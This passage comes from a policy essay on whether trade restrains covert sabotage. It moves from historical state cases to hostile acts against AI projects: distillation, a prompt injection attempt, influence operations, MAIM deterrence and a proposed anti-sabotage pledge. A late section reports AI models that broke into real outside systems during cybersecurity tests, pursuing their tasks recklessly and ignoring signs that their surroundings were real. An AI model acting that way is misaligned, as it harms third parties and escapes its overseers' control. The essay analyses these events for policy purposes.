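| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | United States–Iran: a few hundred million dollars; Israel–Iran: none openly | Two years after discovery, in the press | Iran had almost nothing to cut |

This section covers only cases where sabotage occurred, so it offers little evidence of how often trade prevents it. Suppose that 1,000 pairs of countries trade heavily and sabotage occurs in ten of them, while 100 hostile pairs barely trade and sabotage also occurs in ten. Sabotage would be ten times as common among the pairs that barely trade. A researcher who looked only at the 20 cases would find half in each group and might conclude that trade made no difference. The cases also exclude any sabotage still mistaken for an accident, as Vrbětice was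 for years.

Cases in which no attack happened help to correct this bias. Russian gas continued to cross Ukraine through almost three years of full-scale war, under a contract that earned Ukraine transit fees and gave Russia access to European buyers. Gas kept flowing through the Russian metering station at Sudzha even after Ukrainian troops captured the area around it in August 2024. The flow stopped when the contract expired on 1 January 2025. The station burned that March, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other.

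Both governments therefore spared a pipeline that earned them money. If the German prosecutors are right, Ukrainians had meanwhile blown up one that earned money for Russia but not for Ukraine. This is the best evidence in these cases that a direct loss can restrain sabotage. Total trade between the two countries had little to do with the restraint. Ukraine may also have wanted to avoid angering the European countries that still bought the gas. By March 2025 its troops were retreating from Sudzha, which may have given both armies less reason to protect the station.

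### Covert action that increased trade

Commercial interests can also favour covert action. *Commercial Imperialism?* (Berger, Easterly and colleagues, 2012) examines what happened to trade when the CIA secretly put a foreign leader in power or helped one stay there. The study covers 166 countries between 1947 and 1989, 51 of which had at least one such intervention. Including countries where the CIA did not intervene avoids part of the problem with the cases above.

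Their model compares each country's imports from the United States, as a share of its GDP, in years with and without CIA support for its leader. It controls for changes that affected all countries in a given year and for factors such as income and distance. In the main version, imports from the United States were about 34 percent higher in years with support. A country that normally spent 3 percent of its GDP on American goods would have spent about 4 percent in those years. (The text gives 28.3 percent for a similar version because it treats a log coefficient as a percentage.)

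Total imports did not change, so American companies gained at the expense of other foreign suppliers. Exports to the United States did not rise. The increase in imports from the United States was largest for products that American companies were relatively bad at making, and close to zero in countries where the government accounted for a small share of the economy. Berger and colleagues conclude that the favoured governments bought American goods directly, and calculate that American aid and loans explain at most 16 percent of the effect. An earlier version of the study, *Commercial Imperialism?* (Berger, Easterly and colleagues, 2010), found the increase only in autocracies, whose leaders answer less to the public.

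This does not prove that the CIA acted to win sales, and Berger and colleagues accept that fear of communism was probably the main motive. Their measure leaves out failed interventions, such as the CIA's support for rebels in Angola who never took power. If half of all attempts failed, and each failure reduced trade by as much as each success increased it, the average commercial gain would be zero.

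*No Business Like FIRC Business* finds nearly the opposite for Latin America. Using trade figures from 1873 to 2007, it finds that when the United States imposed regime change on a country, trade between them fell by 45 percent on average, and it suggests that political instability made business harder. A difference in scope cannot fully explain the disagreement. That study covers only the replacement of governments, while much of the CIA's work in the 2012 study was helping leaders already in power, but Berger and colleagues found similar effects for leaders the CIA installed and those it merely supported. The different periods, and the use of total trade instead of imports from the United States, may account for some of the disagreement.

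Some investors seem to have expected to profit from coups. Berger and colleagues cite research by Dube, Kaplan and Naidu on American companies with interests in Iran, Guatemala, Cuba and Chile. Shares in companies that had CIA connections and stood to gain from a coup rose after officials secretly authorised it, and responded more to the authorisation than to the coup itself. This qualifies the idea that secrecy keeps business out of such decisions. The companies that heard about an operation were those likely to benefit, while exporters with something to lose might have learned of it too late to object.

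The CIA was trying to secure friendly governments, which is different from secretly ruining a rival's research. But sabotage could also benefit companies in the attacker's country if it delayed a competitor and let them take its customers. The more the two countries compete in the same markets, the larger that benefit would be.

### The same dispute about democracies

Political scientists have had a similar argument about the democratic peace, the claim that democracies do not fight one another. The evidence for that claim also comes mainly from records of open force, and covert operations are the obvious objection. Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo (2023), in *Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force*, list American efforts that brought down governments they classify as democratic, including those of Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Brazil in 1964. They also cite a count of 16 covert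 American attempts to influence democratic elections between 1947 and 1989.

Critics of democratic peace theory argue that these operations show democracies lack the respect for one another that the theory attributes to them. Defenders answer that governments hid the operations because their voters would have objected. Crandall, Cox and colleagues side with the defenders in *Covert operations, wars, detainee destinations, and the psychology of democratic peace*. They find that covert force between democracies is common, and argue that this fits the theory because public ideas of legitimacy prevent only open aggression. If they are right, shared democracy makes some violence between states covert instead of preventing it, and trade might do the same.

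Downes and Lilley (2010), in *Overt Peace, Covert War?*, point out that the democratic peace has several theories behind it, so a covert operation may contradict one and not another. Similarly, a covert attack on a trading partner counts against the claim that commerce makes nations friendly, but not against the claim that governments avoid acts that they expect would lose them trade. Poznansky (2013), in *Stasis or Decay?*, reconciles covert force with the democratic peace in another way, arguing that a democracy uses it against an elected government that it expects to stop being democratic. Copeland's argument about trade also depends on what states expect in the future.

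The defenders' answer assumes that voters would punish a government if they found out about such an operation. Carnegie and colleagues tested this with a survey experiment and found respondents more favourable to covert intervention against democracies than the theory assumes. Even those who cared most about openness weighed it against the practical advantages of secrecy. Carnegie and colleagues suggest that leaders may choose covert action partly because they correctly expect more public support if it comes to light.

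The finding weakens Ito's argument that voters restrain democracies from fighting important trading partners. If voters will forgive a secret attack on a fellow democracy, they may also forgive one on a trading partner, at least until it costs them money. But the experiment concerned the target's form of government rather than its trade, and people may react differently to a real scandal than they do in a survey.

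## Hostile acts against AI projects, and the arguments about sabotaging them

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly established that a state covertly sabotaged an AI project. The known or alleged hostile acts against the industry are mostly copying, spying and attempts to sway public opinion. The closest case to sabotage came in March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Companies use data centres to train and run AI. The Emirates had long been one of Iran's main trading partners, but that did not prevent the attack. Because Iran attacked openly during a conflict, the case is a poor guide to what a state would do secretly in peacetime. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may increasingly attract adversaries who want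 to harm a rival.

The lack of a known covert case is weaker evidence of restraint for AI projects than for power grids. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that many American AI developers are relatively new and have little experience of sophisticated espionage. A company that struggles to notice a spy will probably also struggle to notice someone altering a few of its results. Governments have also cared about these companies for only a few years, and covert sabotage can stay unexplained for longer than that, as fast16 did for two decades.

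### Copying American models

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The copier sends the stronger model a great many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It can do this through an ordinary customer account, without breaking into anyone's network.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) sets out the allegation against each.

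| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracting records of models' reasoning and training data; attempted prompt injection against Claude Code |
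| StepFun | Taking reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an AI system will read, to make the system do something its operator did not intend. A saboteur could also use it, but here it is part of an accusation about copying.

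Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the companies spread their requests over direct connections, cloud providers and resellers that automatically disguise the customer, so that no single provider would see the whole pattern. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had said in February that Chinese laboratories generated 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Lawfare reported. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also produce.

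China denied the accusation. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributing China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance", but the American agencies had claimed that distillation was the core of how the six companies build their models.

The agencies were much more specific about the companies than about the Chinese government, which they thought was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The 2015 promise covered theft that a government conducts or knowingly supports, which goes beyond being aware of it, so the agencies could be right on every point even if China kept the promise. It is also debatable whether asking a model questions in breach of its owner's terms of use counts as theft.

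Cutting commercial ties might not stop the copying. Lohn notes that the developers' business often depends on giving access to enormous numbers of customers. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, yet the agencies still list GPT models among the targets.

Economic ties did not stop Washington from making public accusations, though they seem to have kept it from imposing sanctions over Salt Typhoon. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mainly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" copying, although Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that this could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing. The September accusation came a few weeks before another planned meeting with Xi. But accusations are easy to make, and the agencies' three recommendations were all for American developers, who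 should detect the copying, change how their models respond to it and share intelligence with one another. Lawfare doubted that the April plan would worry Chinese laboratories.

### Campaigns against data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned. The first group's operators wrote their requests in Chinese and posed as ordinary Americans. They asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, then posted them on X beside links to genuine news stories about power prices. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI linked it to accounts that falsely claimed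 ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

Of the known acts against American AI, the campaign against data centres comes closest to sabotage in its aim, because building fewer of them would slow American developers. But it relied on persuasion and damaged nothing, and it seems to have persuaded hardly anyone. Most of the posts drew little or no visible response, and OpenAI found no sign that they had spread beyond the operators' own activity. OpenAI needs data centres and has a commercial interest in linking their opponents to a foreign government, so its finding that the campaign had little effect is more credible than a claim of great influence would have been.

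OpenAI compares the second campaign with an earlier one in which economic ties were the motive. In 2022 a network of fake accounts denigrated the Australian company Lynas over a planned rare-earths plant in Texas, and later attacked a Canadian and an American company that also planned to produce in North America. Researchers at Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute concluded that the purpose was to harm companies that threatened China's dominance of the rare-earths market. A country that benefits from its trading partners' dependence may therefore act covertly against them to preserve it.

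The campaign against OpenAI took place during a sharp trade dispute, after Trump had announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. This timing fits the idea that states become more hostile as their economic ties weaken. But the campaign also followed a Communist Party meeting that made AI a higher national priority, and the two explanations cannot be separated in a single case.

On 3 November 2026, American voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warn in *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) against crediting China with these results. People object to data centres because of electricity prices, water use and noise, and nobody has shown that the posts changed any votes.

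### The Nvidia allegations

Hannas and Chang urge the same caution about Nvidia, the main supplier of advanced AI chips. In autumn 2026, news reports alleged that a suspected Chinese intelligence operative had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China denies the allegation. Nvidia's board has announced an independent investigation and said it has no reason to believe that company secrets or national security information leaked.

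Hannas and Chang point out that the allegations do not prove that anyone passed technology to China or that Huang did anything improper in a national security sense. They also distinguish spying from conflicts of interest, personal misconduct and smuggling chips past export controls, because each requires different evidence and a different remedy. Even a confirmed attempt to spy on Nvidia would not be evidence of an attempt to sabotage it.

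They worry that an excessive response could weaken the American industry it was meant to protect. If Washington cut commercial ties over an unproven case of spying, it would also have fewer ties it could threaten to cut later.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think sabotage of AI projects could keep the peace. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed an idea they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might be able to dominate every other state. Its rivals would foresee this and sabotage the project first, by anything from covertly degrading its training to bombing its data centres. If every government expected this, none would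 have much reason to try for dominance. The three proposers believed the leading AI powers were already in this position.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and so produce ever better AI systems. They argue that this could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and that the developer might lose control of the resulting systems.

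The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can retaliate after an attack. But under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, so Hendrycks and Khoja say that it does not depend on retaliation or attribution. A government may decide that a project is a waste of money if it is sure that someone will sabotage it, even if it cannot tell who.

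This is right but incomplete, because another part of their proposal does need attribution. They want states to begin with mild interference and escalate, so that each step shows a rival how worried the interfering state is. The rival will not learn this if it mistakes the interference for a software fault or blames a different country. The state would therefore have to make its role at least apparent, which would expose it to the reprisals that secrecy avoids.

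Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether trade or shared ownership would deter a saboteur. They mention the AI chip supply chain only as a weakness, so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years. Their analogy is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, in which the United States had almost no trade with Iran to lose.

### Would the threat work?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A government loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well try. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. Even with an 80 percent chance that a rival will wreck it, its expected value is 20, twice its cost. The project is worth starting unless the chance of sabotage exceeds 90 percent.

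Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still be useful against a government determined to race. They argue that the government would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These are reasonable arguments that sabotage could delay a rival, but weaker arguments that fear of sabotage would prevent the race.

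Another objection is that governments cannot see how far their rivals have progressed. Jason Ross Arnold warns that poor visibility and sudden advances could catch them by surprise. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps also sees much of the danger in the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments are likely to miscalculate. David Abecassis adds that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose inspections and other forms of verification to improve visibility.

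MAIM did not create the problem, but a government that plans to sabotage a rival at the right moment needs much better information than one that only wants to defend itself. If it acts on a false alarm, it puts its trade at risk to stop something that was not happening.

Critics also doubt the premises. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead, because American and Chinese AI were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn those months into an insurmountable gap. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, examines the argument premise by premise and gives the first about a 70 percent chance of being true. That premise depends largely on whether Chinese leaders come to take seriously the possibility of a decisive American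 advantage. If an argument needed three independent premises, each with a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 34 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the complaint that MAIM lacks clear red lines by pointing out that nobody has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what would trigger a response. Vague threats may well have helped deter such an attack, but an attacker saving its access for a war would also have left the grid alone.

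In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose relying much less on threats and making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, so that a rival would gain little from one. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against some protective measures, because a rival could see them as preparation for a bid for dominance.

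### Stokes on sabotage by the country that is behind

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, examines the choices that the United States and China would face if AGI existed or were imminent. He suggests that the country that is behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his view that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also discusses bombing data centres, but according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, he calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

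The remark about retaliation matters because fear of military escalation is one of the best explanations for why neither China nor the United States has openly damaged the other's infrastructure. If a cyberattack on an AI laboratory would not risk escalation, one of the strongest existing restraints would not protect the laboratory. Stokes says he is only speculating. He is also an American discussing what his own government might do to China, which is a reason not to treat sabotage as something only Beijing would consider. He advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

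He is less worried than Hendrycks and Khoja about the advantage a lead in AI would bring. He argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might be difficult. He also doubts that AGI is as central a goal for Chinese developers as it is for those in Silicon Valley. Both points would reduce the motive for sabotage. He recommends keeping American resources and technology from helping China develop AI. That would leave China with less to lose by damaging the American industry. He also wants the two governments to set up diplomatic channels on AI.

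### When sabotaging an AI project would pay

Under the condition in the theory section, a hidden attack is worthwhile when its benefit (B) exceeds the attacker's direct loss (s·D) plus its expected reprisal loss (a·r·T). In that section's example, trade worth 100 produced an expected loss of only 6. A government that expected a rival's AI to leave it permanently inferior would accept a far greater loss to prevent that.

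High stakes alone don't make an attack worthwhile, though, because sabotage usually only delays the rival's project. Suppose a government values avoiding permanent inferiority at 1,000, ten times the value of its trade with the rival, and expects to lose 6 by attacking. If an attack reduced the chance of permanent inferiority from 30 to 27 percent, it would be worth 30, and the government would attack. If it reduced the chance only to 29.5 percent, it would be worth 5, and the government would be deterred. The smaller reduction may be more realistic for an attack on one American laboratory, because the United States has several strong developers and another could take the lead. Nuclear weapons also reduce the stakes. IAPS doubts that even AI-powered attacks could disable a whole nuclear arsenal, so a country that fell behind might still have dozens of warheads to deter its rival.

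The victim also has a lot at stake. Washington shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect a trade truce, but it might act very differently if it believed China had wrecked a project vital to its security. If the chance of a complete break in trade (r) rose from 0.1 to 0.8, with an even chance of attribution, the expected reprisal loss in the example would rise from 5 to 40, enough to deter an attack worth 30. Trade may therefore be a stronger deterrent to sabotage of a project both sides consider vital than its record against spying suggests, provided the victim can tell what happened.

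Sabotage of an AI project is hard to identify because these projects also fail for many innocent reasons, including software bugs, faulty chips, bad data and ideas that don't work. Suppose a laboratory has 20 serious setbacks, one of which was caused by sabotage. Its investigators find apparent signs of tampering in 80 percent of setbacks caused by sabotage and, by mistake, in 5 percent of the others. On average they will flag 0.8 genuine cases and 0.95 false ones, so a flagged setback has only a 46 percent chance of being sabotage. If they are then 75 percent sure which country was responsible, the chance that this country sabotaged the project is about 34 percent, and few governments would break off trade on that basis.

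Developers have some advantages over the owner of a burned warehouse, because they can repeat a computation and compare the results, ideally on a separate system that a program like fast16 could not have reached. But attackers are improving too. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish, which would lower both a and r.

If reprisal is unlikely, deterrence depends mostly on the attacker's direct loss. Shared chip suppliers could make that loss large. Suppose an attack on a supplier does damage of 200 and the attacker's own companies bear 20 percent of it. The attacker then loses 40. If export controls have already reduced that share to 2 percent, it loses only 4. Export controls, which may encourage theft, would then also weaken a restraint on sabotage. An attack on a shared supplier also delays both sides, so it may not narrow the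 gap for a country that is behind. Such an attack makes more sense for a country that can make its own chips. Shared suppliers would not deter a precise attack on one laboratory's work.

Cross-ownership would give a rival state a financial stake in the laboratory it might sabotage. If China owned 20 percent of an American AI company worth $1 trillion (20 percent is the limit Bostrom suggests for any one country), sabotage that lowered the company's value by 5 percent would lose China $10 billion. That might prevent sabotage for commercial advantage, but it is a small loss for a government that fears for its security. China could even profit overall. If the American company's delay raised the value of Chinese competitors by $20 billion and the Chinese state owned 60 percent of them, it would gain $12 billion. China has several competing projects, so shareholding would deter it less than it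 would deter a country with none.

Secrecy creates a further problem, because a saboteur could sell its shares before investors learned of the setback and the price fell. But a large sale just before an unexplained failure would be suspicious, and might give investigators the evidence they lacked.

Distillation may already give China a different kind of stake in American models. If copying is as important to Chinese developers as the American agencies claim, damage to those models would slow them too. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". But China has no such stake in a model that its developer keeps to itself, because nobody else can distil it. Sabotaging the most alarming kind of project, a secret one meant to produce a decisive advantage, would therefore not slow Chinese developers in this way.

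### AI models that broke out of tests

Events in 2026 may have given states a new way to explain an attack. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

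A government caught attacking a foreign laboratory could now say that an AI system had escaped from a test, an excuse that would have sounded absurd before 2026. This could leave the victim unsure whether anyone had intended the attack, even though it would not hide which country the attack came from. Suppose the evidence makes a deliberate attack four times as likely as an accident, so that the victim is 80 percent confident the attack was deliberate. If such accidents become four times as common, the same evidence leaves it only 50 percent confident. The victim might then hesitate to respond, particularly if it wanted a reason to do nothing so that it could preserve its trade.

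The excuse that a model escaped from a test would suit some attacks much better than others. Such a model would probably leave a messy trail through the systems it reached, and it is hard to see how it would accidentally make small, well-chosen changes to one rival's research. The victim could also ask for the test records, which a company that had made an honest mistake would probably have. A government that refused to provide any would look guilty. Anyone who blames an escaped model also admits that the attack came from their side, which gives the victim grounds to demand compensation or new safeguards.

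Real accidents may be more dangerous than false excuses. If an American model broke into a Chinese laboratory during a test, the break-in could look like sabotage, and China might respond before anyone established what had happened. RAND explored this kind of uncertainty in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times. Players acting as senior American officials had to advise the president about a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute.

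### What a promise against sabotage would need

The United States and China have begun to talk about such risks. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, had argued that high-level meetings should cover AI safety because instability that AI creates in one country can quickly spread to others.

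An incident channel would be most useful for accidents. If an American model entered a Chinese network during a test, the United States could report it within hours, before China drew its own conclusions. Prompt reports would also make a claim of accident less convincing in cases where it came only after China had found the intruder. But talking about incidents does not commit either government to leave the other's projects alone.

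A promise to do so would have to cover damage, which the 2015 agreement left out, and it could not depend on motive as that agreement did. A government that corrupts a rival's training data may do so for commercial, military or political reasons, and the victim will rarely know which. The promise would also have to address projects that serve both civilian and military purposes. If it exempted military work, it might protect very little, because the same model can write business software and help plan an attack. If it covered military work, both governments would have to give up the option of sabotaging each other's military projects, which they may want to keep.

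The word "knowingly" would be a larger loophole than it was in 2015, because a government could also claim not to have known what an AI system was doing during a test. The two sides could largely close it if each accepted responsibility for stopping any attack on the other's AI projects from its own territory, whoever or whatever began it, and for preserving the records.

The hardest problem is establishing that sabotage has occurred, because a pledge might fail over a single disputed case. Investigators would need to examine the damaged system and perhaps the suspected attacker's records. Neither government would readily let a rival inspect its best laboratory. They might accept technical experts from a third country, who would report only whether they found tampering and where it seemed to come from.

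The promise would also need a penalty that the victim was willing to impose. The 2015 agreement had no penalty. The two governments could agree beforehand on a limited one, such as suspending particular licences or investments. That would be more credible than threatening to end all trade, but it might be too small to deter a government that believed it was about to lose the race.

Such a government would need assurance about the race itself. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that promises of peaceful use would satisfy a rival, and they would probably oppose a complete ban on sabotage, because they rely on the threat of it to enforce limits on dangerous projects. A conditional promise might fit their view better: each side would leave the other's projects alone as long as those projects stayed within limits that both could check, for example by inspecting data centres. The inspectors would have to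 confirm that a project was within the limits without learning how to damage it.
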